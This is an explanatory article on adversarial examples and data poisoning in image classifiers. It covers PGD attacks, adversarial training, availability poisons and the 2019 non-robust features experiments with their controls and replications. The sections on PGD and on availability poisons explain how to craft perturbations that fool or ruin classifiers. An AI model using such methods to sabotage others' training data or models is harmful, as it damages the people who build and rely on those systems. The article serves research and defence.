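# Training on Adversarial Examples: The Non-Robust Features Experiments and the Data Poisons They Implied

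## What are adversarial examples and availability poisons?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on faintly altered pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label, such as a dog marked "cat". The classifiers still recognised unaltered pictures well above chance. The same faint alterations, made to pictures that keep their correct labels, can ruin a classifier trained on them.

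These results build on two ideas from machine learning security. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a trained classifier misclassify it. An availability poison is a change to training data meant to lower the overall accuracy of models trained on it.

### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an image x with label y, and it is high when the network gives y a low probability. Training starts from random parameters. The training program takes a small batch of labelled images, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in parameter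 space that increases the loss fastest), moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Low loss on the training images does not guarantee good performance on new ones, so researchers hold back a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in 10 classes, so random guessing scores 10%. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so guessing scores 0.1%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, reached a clean accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on ImageNet after ordinary training.

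### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The name "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign it to a class they chose. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, a well-known network, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. Random noise does much less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, networks still classified about half of them correctly, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

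Later work usually sets a maximum size for the change in advance and looks for the most damaging change within that limit, called the perturbation budget, ε. A norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value in the image move by up to eight levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) treats changes of this size as imperceptible. Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). That budget allows a change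 of about 2.3 levels per value if spread evenly, or a jump of half the full range if concentrated on one value. Neither norm matches human vision closely. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the ℓ∞ norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the entire image.

### Projected gradient descent

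Attacks use the same gradient machinery as training, but with the roles exchanged: the parameters stay fixed and the image changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in one step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and is now the standard attack, largely because of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Under an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

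xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the projection that keeps the result within the budget. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the current image through the network and compute, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
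3. Move each value by α in that direction.
4. Bring any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two pixel levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Suppose a pixel starts at 120 and the gradient pushes it upwards at every step. It reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. Under an ℓ2 budget, each step instead has a fixed overall length along the gradient, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it grows longer.

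PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had very similar losses, which suggests that a single run usually comes close to the worst perturbation a gradient-based search can find.

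The version above is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss on the correct label and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t as its target and takes steps that lower the loss L(θ, x, t). For a picture of a hen, the target might be "ostrich". The relabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues depend on targeted attacks because each image needs a specific new label.

### Transfer and adversarial training

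An attacker needs a network's parameters to compute these gradients, but the resulting image often fools other, separately trained networks too. This is called transfer, and the network the perturbation was made for is called the crafting model. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks of different designs and between networks with no training images in common, but it was only partial. On handwritten digits, adversarial examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20% of the time, and examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 7% of the time. Random noise of somewhat greater size fooled neither.

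Models that misclassify the same adversarial image also tend to give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues created adversarial images to fool a deep network, then tested a much simpler linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 85% of the time. Some of this agreement could come from digits that are easy to confuse, but so much agreement would be unlikely if the perturbation only scrambled the image.

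The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the program first runs an attack such as PGD against the current network and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over θ the average of ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. Its clean accuracy was 87%, against 95% for a network with ordinary training. Transferred examples did less harm: seven-step PGD left 50% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients and 64% when it used those of an independently trained copy.

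Adversarial training has a very different effect from training on a fixed set of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reruns the attack at every step, so the network has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each image. A network trained on a fixed set only has to fit those exact images, as Fowl and colleagues stress, and can rely on whatever the perturbations contain.

### Availability poisons

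Data poisoning attacks a model during training rather than at test time. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) distinguish integrity attacks, which let particular malicious inputs through while the system otherwise works, from availability attacks, which make the system fail for its normal users. An availability poison is meant to destroy the model's accuracy on clean inputs, whereas a backdoor preserves that accuracy and makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears in the input.

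The setting, or threat model, that Fowl and colleagues describe has two parties, a poisoner and a victim. The poisoner may change every training image within the budget but may not change the labels. The victim then trains a network, the victim model, from scratch on the poisoned data. The poisoner does not know the victim model's architecture, its starting parameters or the training routine. The lower the victim model's clean accuracy, the more successful the poisoner is.

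Control over every image is a strong assumption. Earlier poisoning research usually let the attacker control only a small share of the data, for instance through false feedback to an online malware detector. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) defend this assumption by pointing out that the poisoner may be the data's owner. An organisation might agree to release data for peer assessment or academic research without wanting the recipient to build a working model from it.

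The poisoner's task is an optimisation problem on two levels. The inner level is the victim's training, which finds the parameters that best fit the perturbed images. The outer level is the choice of perturbations, which should make those parameters as bad as possible on clean images:

maximise over δ the average of L(θ(δ), x, y) on clean data, where θ(δ) minimises Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the perturbation of the i-th training image, and each δᵢ must stay within the budget. The problem is hard because any change to the perturbations also changes θ(δ), the parameters of the trained network.

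For some simple models, such as support vector machines, attackers can use mathematical conditions that exactly describe the result of training to compute how the trained model responds to a change in the data. This isn't possible for deep networks, so to improve the perturbations by one gradient step, the poisoner would have to trace their influence through the victim's entire training run. With batches of 128 images, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 parameter updates, and training needs many passes. Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated the victim's training with a limited number of steps that their method could run in reverse, but according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they applied this only to a single-layer network.

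Other methods replace the exact problem with an easier one. Feng and colleagues trained a second network to generate the perturbations while it followed the training of a simulated victim classifier. With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, this cut the clean accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 classifier from 77% to 29%. Adversarial attacks raise the loss, but Huang and colleagues chose noise that lowers it almost to zero on each training image, leaving the network little error to learn from. Fowl and colleagues later used ordinary adversarial examples as poisons.

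Much of this work presents poisoning as protection. Huang and colleagues were concerned with people who post photographs online and do not want companies to train face recognition systems on them. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could perturb users' images before publishing them. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the protective and hostile uses as technically similar and different mainly in intent, and they note that companies could also use the technique against competitors. It is unclear how well poisoning protects anyone in practice. The owner cannot change the perturbation after releasing an image, but whoever collects the image can try countermeasures for years. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that researchers had tested most protections of this general kind only against opponents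 who adapt little or not at all, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks was scarce.

### Explanations before 2019

Researchers disagreed about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the examples occupy very low-probability "pockets" that lie close to almost every image but that random sampling almost never hits. They doubted that overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training set, could fully explain the examples, because the same examples also fooled networks trained on different data.

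Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity in high dimensions. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. Each input changes very little, but an image has thousands of inputs and the effects add up. Tanay and Griffin objected that the classifier's response to the unperturbed image also grows with n, so the change need not grow relative to that response. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier remained just as visible. They proposed that a class boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data, without reducing accuracy. On this view, the strongest adversarial examples result from overfitting, and suitable regularisation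 (a penalty on complicated solutions) should remove them.

Another proposed explanation for adversarial examples is high-dimensional geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. They also proved that for any classifier with a fixed error rate on this task, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the dimension n grows. The proof applies to spheres, not real images, and Ilyas and colleagues observe that researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, which would be unexpected if geometry alone prevented robustness.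 The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Other explanations held that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural images. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found that they mostly fall where a statistical model of the training images assigns low probability. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if natural images form a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, many directions lead off that surface, and ordinary training does little to determine how the classifier labels images off the surface.

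These accounts disagree about the mechanism, but most treat adversarial examples as by-products of limited data, high dimension or unfamiliar inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues came closest to a different view when they argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn similar weights, and that networks learn those weights because they generalise. If the perturbations are only by-products, there is no reason to expect a change that turns a network's answer from "dog" to "cat" to contain information about real cats. A new CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on such images, each labelled with its randomly chosen target class, should then score about 10% on clean test images.

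## What did the 2019 experiment do, and what did it find?

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test, and their CIFAR-10 classifiers scored far above chance, with 63.3% accuracy in one version of the experiment and 43.7% in a harder one.

### Building the relabelled training sets

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on the original images with their correct labels. This is the crafting model, and Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18.
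2. For each training image x with label y, choose a target class t.
3. Run a targeted PGD attack on the crafting model, starting from x, to find a nearby image x′ that the model assigns to t.
4. Store x′ with the label t and discard y.
5. Train a new network from random parameters on the stored pairs, with ordinary training.
6. Measure its clean accuracy on the original test set.

The attack in step 3 took 100 steps of length 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget was 0.5, which five steps in a straight line would use up, so most of the steps went into finding the best perturbation of the permitted size. The new network was trained only on modified images and then tested on unmodified ones.

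The second dataset was Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Ilyas and colleagues needed adversarially trained models for comparison, and they chose this subset because adversarial training on all of ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of compute. They used an ℓ2 budget of 3. Spread evenly over an image of the usual 224 × 224 pixels, this allows a change of about two levels per colour value, slightly less than the budget of 0.5 allows on the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

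### One dog in both versions

The two versions of the experiment differ only in how they choose the target class t. The random-target version picks t from all the classes with equal probability. If t is "cat" for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, PGD adjusts the pixels until the crafting model classifies the picture as a cat. The picture then enters the new training set labeled "cat", although a person still sees a dog. Another photograph of a dog might be labeled "ship" or "truck".

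About one draw in ten picks the image's own class, so some dogs keep the label "dog". Even so, nothing in the pictures predicts the labels before the perturbation, because every label gets the same mixture of roughly one-tenth dogs, one-tenth cats, one-tenth ships and so on.

In the shifted-target version, every image of class y gets the target y + 1, and the last class wraps round to the first. The standard CIFAR-10 class order runs "deer", "dog", "frog", so PGD perturbs every deer towards "dog" and every dog towards "frog". Each perturbed image is then labelled with its target class.

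This version is harder because the visible content of each training image now perfectly predicts its incorrect label. A network could fit the whole training set by learning, for example, to label images that look like dogs as frogs, but if it learned only this rule, it would get almost every test image wrong. To score well on the test set, it has to rely on the perturbations despite the simple visible pattern in the training set.

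The shifted targets also rule out the possibility that the network scored well by learning from small changes the attack made to visible features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single visible feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation that can move it by at most about 0.1. If cats and dogs receive random labels, the feature averages zero under both labels before the attack. After the attack, it averages about +0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among pictures labelled "dog". A network could learn from this difference and classify real cats correctly without using any of the brittle patterns that the experiment was meant to isolate. Shifting the targets instead swaps the two labels, so the pictures labelled "cat" are all dogs. The attack moves their feature only from −1 to −0.9, and a network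 that relied on it would misclassify real cats as dogs.

### Clean accuracy

Both relabelled sets taught networks to classify ordinary images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target relabelled set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target relabelled set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a network can generalise to new images using non-robust features alone. These are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. The shifted-target result is the stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy, because the link between visible content and label in the training set would have led the network to the wrong class on new images.

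The Restricted ImageNet scores need some care because the nine groups are very unequal. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. ImageNet's usual evaluation set has the same number of images in each class, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. That strategy would do poorly on the relabelled training sets, though. Random targets make all nine labels equally common. With shifted targets, if the groups follow the order in which Ilyas and colleagues list them, only the insect pictures, about a tenth of the set, are labelled "dog". But the scores still mostly measure how well the networks recognise dogs, and they are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

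Other researchers have reproduced the CIFAR-10 result, though the shifted-target score varies. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) obtained 62.0% with random targets, almost the same as the original, but 33.4% with shifted targets, ten points below the original. Nakkiran (*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, 2019) ran the shifted-target version with ResNet-18 and ten PGD steps. Clean accuracy was 33.2% with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, and 23.7% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

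All these scores are well above 10%, but it is unclear what makes some higher than others. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ilyas and colleagues' paper asked how sensitive the result was to the perturbation budget, but the published results use one budget per dataset. Nakkiran used an ℓ2 budget five times larger, but also a different network and number of attack steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget.

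### Controls

One control replaced the crafting model with an adversarially trained network and changed nothing else. Perturbations within the budget seldom change such a network's predictions, so the attack should add little that predicts the target class. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2% with random targets and from 43.7% to 5.8% with shifted targets. The original result therefore depends on a crafting model whose predictions small perturbations can change, and neither relabelling nor adding just any small PGD perturbation is enough to produce it.

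The 25.2% is still well above chance. The faint changes to visible features that Engstrom and colleagues describe could explain this, since an attack on an adversarially trained model has to work mainly through features that are hard to change. The shifted-target score fits the same explanation, because accuracy dropped below chance when the visible content pointed to the wrong label, and the network mostly gave the shifted answer.

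Ilyas and colleagues also had to decide when to measure accuracy. Researchers usually set aside some training images as a validation set, track the network's accuracy on them and keep the version that does best. Here the validation images would also come from the relabelled set, so a network that had learned to call every dog a frog would do very well on them and very badly on real photographs. Choosing the version with the best test score would use the test set to select the result it is supposed to measure. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy at the end of training. This choice particularly affects the control, in which networks were trained on the adversarially trained model's perturbations. Their clean accuracy declined during training, so they had earlier scored higher than the reported 25.2% and 5.8%.

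The training settings raise a similar problem. Ilyas and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of settings, varying the learning rate (three values), the batch size (two values), whether to lower the learning rate during training, and whether to use data augmentation (random alterations such as flips and crops). They do not specify which score they used to choose among the combinations. If they used accuracy on the test set, the reported figures would be somewhat too high.

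They addressed this concern with CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers had collected for the same ten classes. The random-target network scored 55% on it, about eight points below its score on the original test set, and the shifted-target network scored 44%, almost the same as before. CIFAR-10.1 contains slightly different kinds of images from CIFAR-10, and both networks did better on it than the usual relationship between scores on the two test sets would predict. Repeated use of the original test set therefore cannot explain most of the effect.

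### Transfer and learning from the perturbations

If different networks learn the same non-robust features, that would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. A perturbation that changes a feature used by one network would fool any other network that uses the feature in a similar way. An architecture that learns a lot from ResNet-50's perturbations should therefore be easy to fool with them.

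Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They measured two things for each:

- **Learning:** the clean accuracy of a network with that architecture after training on the shifted-target set made with ResNet-50.
- **Transfer:** how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled a network with that architecture after ordinary training.

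Clean accuracy ranged from roughly 25% to 50%, and transfer success from roughly 60% to 100%. Architectures that learned more from the perturbed images were also easier to fool. The relationship held when Ilyas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the second network gave the target class, not just any wrong answer. All five architectures learned from the set, so the perturbations do not work simply by encoding the parameters of one ResNet-50.

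The correlation is weak evidence, however, because it rests on only five architectures, one of which is the crafting model's own. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, noticed that VGG lay far behind the other four. Nakano also pointed out that the comparison measures how well each architecture captures the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses, which may differ from how well it learns non-robust features in general.

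Nakkiran provided stronger evidence by changing the amount of transfer directly. The method attacks one network, f, while using ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, to keep the perturbation from transferring. Each PGD step reduces the sum

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L(f, x, t) is now the loss of network f on image x with label t. The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct one. Under the ℓ2 budget, ordinary PGD fooled a newly trained network into giving the target class 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran's perturbations did so only 1.7% of the time, although they still fooled f in 99.3% of cases.

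Networks could not learn the correct classes from these perturbations. A new network trained on a shifted-target set built with them had a clean accuracy of 2.8%, compared with 33.2% when the set was built with ordinary PGD. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the accuracies were 2.5% and 23.7%. When Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's set to the five-architecture comparison, the new point fell close to the existing trend line.

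The low scores have two possible causes. Nakkiran's second term may prevent the attack from adding features of the target class, but it also rewards any change that makes the image look more like its original class to the other networks. With shifted targets, those changes would strengthen the association between the original class's features and the wrong label. Random targets avoid this problem because the new label is unrelated to the original class. Crawford and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 11.3% with random targets, which is close to guessing, and 7.8% with shifted targets. Perturbations that do not transfer therefore seem to contain almost nothing that helps a new network recognise the target class. The results also show that an attack can fool a network without using features that generalise, so the 2019 experiment does not explain every adversarial example.

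### The "robustified" dataset

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They took a CIFAR-10 image x and a second, randomly chosen image, then changed the second by gradient descent until both produced nearly the same values in an adversarially trained model's last layer before the output. They gave the altered image the label of x. Since the starting image was unrelated to that label, only features that the adversarially trained model used should predict it. Ordinary training on this "robustified" set gave an accuracy of 85.4% on clean test images, 48.2% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and 21.9% with a budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original data gave 95.3%, 4.5% and 0%, while adversarial training gave 90.8%, 82.5% and 70.9%. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard model in place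 of the adversarially trained one, the resulting network reached 87.7% on clean images but only 0.8% at the smaller attack budget and 0% at the larger. Changing the data alone could thus make ordinary training produce a much more robust network, though still a far less robust one than adversarial training.

Later tests with ℓ∞ attacks found that this robustness was limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the robustified set and trained a network with 84.5% clean accuracy. Under attack it kept 42.2% accuracy with a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% with 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. These attacks are more severe than those in the 2019 tests. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with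 an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, seven times the smaller 2019 budget. The results do not contradict the original measurements, but they show that the filtering was incomplete. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the answers of separately trained networks, which suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. They argue that robust features can be made up of many non-robust ones, so a new network can still learn the non-robust ones from a filtered image.

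## How can a network learn correct classes from images that all look mislabelled?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that an image contains many patterns that predict its class, and that a small perturbation can reverse some of them but not others. In the relabelled sets, the reversed patterns match the new labels. A network that learns these patterns can use them to classify ordinary images, where they predict the true class.

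### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a real number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution, which the training and test images come from.

A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if

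E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over labelled images from the distribution. The feature tends to be positive for class +1 and negative for class −1, and a larger ρ means a closer match. If the two classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label.

A feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. The attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image separately, and the feature must still point towards the correct class on average.

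A **useful, non-robust** feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The worst perturbations must therefore make its average correlation with the true label negative, not just weaker.

A classifier in this framework computes a weighted sum of its features, adds a constant, and outputs the sign of the result. In a deep network, the features are the values in the last layer before the output. Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not the feature is robust. A pattern that people cannot see is therefore as useful to the classifier as ears or tails if it is equally predictive. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still uses these definitions.

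The attack that builds a relabelled set cannot reverse the robust features, so it has to work mainly through the non-robust ones. This gives the two sets different correlations:

- **Random targets:** non-robust features correlate positively with the new label, and robust features have a correlation close to zero.
- **Shifted targets:** non-robust features again correlate positively with the new label, but robust features correlate negatively with it, because they still indicate the original class.

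These are the correlations that Ilyas and colleagues aim for, and an attack on a trained network only approximates them.

### An example with 401 numbers

These definitions are loosely based on an artificial data distribution that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues described in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In the version below, an "image" is 401 numbers, and both classes are equally common. One large coordinate equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other 400 coordinates is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1.

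The sign of a single small coordinate matches y only 58% of the time. Averaging all 400 keeps the mean at 0.2y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√400 = 0.05. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches y about 99.997% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can move every small coordinate by 0.4 against the true class, which changes its mean from 0.2y to −0.2y. The average is then wrong about 99.997% of the time, although each coordinate has moved by less than half its natural spread. The attacker can also move the large coordinate from 1 to 0.6, but cannot change its sign.

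Under the definitions, the large coordinate has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which falls to 0.4 under attack, so it is a robust feature. The average of the small coordinates, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.97, which falls to −0.97 under attack, so it is a useful, non-robust feature.

Better training cannot avoid this weakness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this distribution, any classifier with an error rate of e on clean data has an accuracy of at most 9e under attack, where 9 is the ratio of 90% to 10%. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can therefore be at most 9% accurate under attack, even if it learned from unlimited data.

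Suppose the model used to craft the relabelled sets classifies each input by the sign of the average of its small coordinates. The large coordinate doesn't affect the model's output, so the attack leaves that coordinate unchanged.

**Shifted targets.** With only two classes, the target is always the other class, t = −y. The attack moves each small coordinate by 0.4 towards t, so its mean changes from −0.2t to −0.2t + 0.4t = 0.2t. The small coordinates are now related to the new label as they were to the true label before the attack. The large coordinate still equals y, which is −t, 90% of the time.

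The best classifier for this set weighs the evidence from both. Writing A for the average of the small coordinates and x₁ for the large one, the logarithm of the odds in favour of +1 is

160 · A − 2.2 · x₁

The 160 comes from 400 coordinates that each contribute 0.4 times their value, and 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9. The minus sign is there because the classifier learns to associate the large coordinate with the wrong class.

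On a typical clean image of class +1, A is about 0.2 and x₁ is 1, so the total is 32 − 2.2 = 29.8. The first term varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 8, so the typical total is 3.7 standard deviations above zero. The classifier is wrong on about one clean image in 11,000, an accuracy of about 99.99%. It learned the wrong sign for the large coordinate, but the small coordinates almost always outweigh it.

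**Random targets.** Here t is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the true class. Images that are already in their target class are left alone, and their small coordinates have mean 0.2y = 0.2t. The attack moves the others as before, and theirs also have mean 0.2t. The large coordinate matches t exactly half the time and contains no information about it. The best classifier therefore ignores it and uses the sign of A, which is right on 99.997% of clean images. (An actual attack would usually push the images already in their target class further in the same direction, which would only strengthen the link between A and t.)

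| | Original data | Random targets | Shifted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the large coordinate with the label | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Correlation of the small coordinates' average with the label | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clean accuracy of the best classifier for the set | 99.998% | 99.997% | 99.991% |

The example also explains the control in which Ilyas and colleagues crafted the images with an adversarially trained model. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarially training a simple linear classifier on this distribution gives 90% accuracy with or without an attack, the accuracy available from the large coordinate alone. An attack on such a model moves the large coordinate without changing its sign and leaves the small ones unchanged. With shifted targets, both kinds of feature are then paired with the wrong class, so a new classifier learns the wrong answer from both.

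### Why real networks do worse

The classifiers in the example score almost perfectly, while the CIFAR-10 network trained on shifted targets reached 43.7%. One important difference is how well the robust features predict the label. In the example, the large coordinate is wrong 10% of the time, so a classifier does better by relying on the small ones. If the large coordinate were always right, the rule "answer the opposite of the large coordinate" would fit the shifted-target set perfectly and fail on every clean image. Photographs are closer to this case because their visible content almost always identifies the original class. A network can fit the training set with robust features, non-robust features or a mixture, and its accuracy on clean images depends on which it learns more readily.

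Both kinds of feature affect what the networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the shifted-target network on clean images with shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as the correct answer for a dog. It scored 16.2%, compared with about 6% if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The network trained on the adversarially trained model's perturbations scored 65.5% on the same test, because it had mostly learned the visible rule.

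Engstrom and colleagues argue from these figures that ordinary PGD does more than leak a few faint features of the target class, since the network relied on the non-robust features more than the robust ones. In Nakkiran's version with an ℓ2 budget, the network also did better on true labels than on shifted ones, but only by 33.2% to 27.3%. With an ℓ∞ budget the preference reversed, and the network gave the shifted answer 40.4% of the time and the true one 23.7%.

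Random targets remove this conflict, which may explain why they gave higher accuracy, but ordinary training still did much better. Crawford and colleagues suggest that even good perturbations should not produce perfect accuracy, because the perturbed images differ from the clean test images and the perturbations may use too narrow a range of features.

### Proofs for simple networks

The example assumes that the new classifier is the best possible one. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) instead analyses the classifier that gradient training produces. It studies a two-class network with one hidden layer, trained for unlimited time in infinitely small steps. It assumes that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product ⟨x, z⟩ of any two of them (the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel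 values) is close to zero relative to the images' magnitudes.

An earlier theorem shows that such a network classifies an image z by the sign of

F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where the sum runs over all N training images and every λₙ is positive. The network compares z with each training image and adds up the results, counting images of class +1 positively and images of class −1 negatively. The gradient of F is the vector v = Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ, so the strongest attack towards a target t adds ε · t · v/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. To a person this perturbation looks like noise, but it is a weighted sum of the whole training set.

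A second network then trains on the perturbed images with their target labels tₙ. The same theorem applies to it, so its decision depends on each label multiplied by its image. For the perturbation, this product is tₙ · ε · tₙ · v/‖v‖. Since tₙ² = 1, the target disappears, and every image contributes the same vector, ε · v/‖v‖. For the original image, the product is tₙxₙ, which has a random sign when the targets are random. The second network therefore classifies z by the sign of

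(weighted average of tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩) + ε · F(z)/‖v‖

The second term always has the same sign as the first network's output. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the training set grows, but the second shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With enough training images, the second term is larger and the two networks agree. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

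This argument does not extend directly to shifted targets. If tₙ = −yₙ, the original images no longer cancel out, and their sum opposes F(z). Kumano and colleagues treat that case only by also assuming that standard classifiers rely on non-robust features. Li and Li (2024) support this assumption in a different setting. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, they prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained in the standard way on artificial structured data learns mainly non-robust features, and that adversarial training strengthens the robust ones.

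Near-orthogonality also severely limits the size of the perturbation, to order √(d/N), where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of training images. The sizes allowed in practice are of order √d, which is about 220 times larger for 50,000 training images, ignoring constants.

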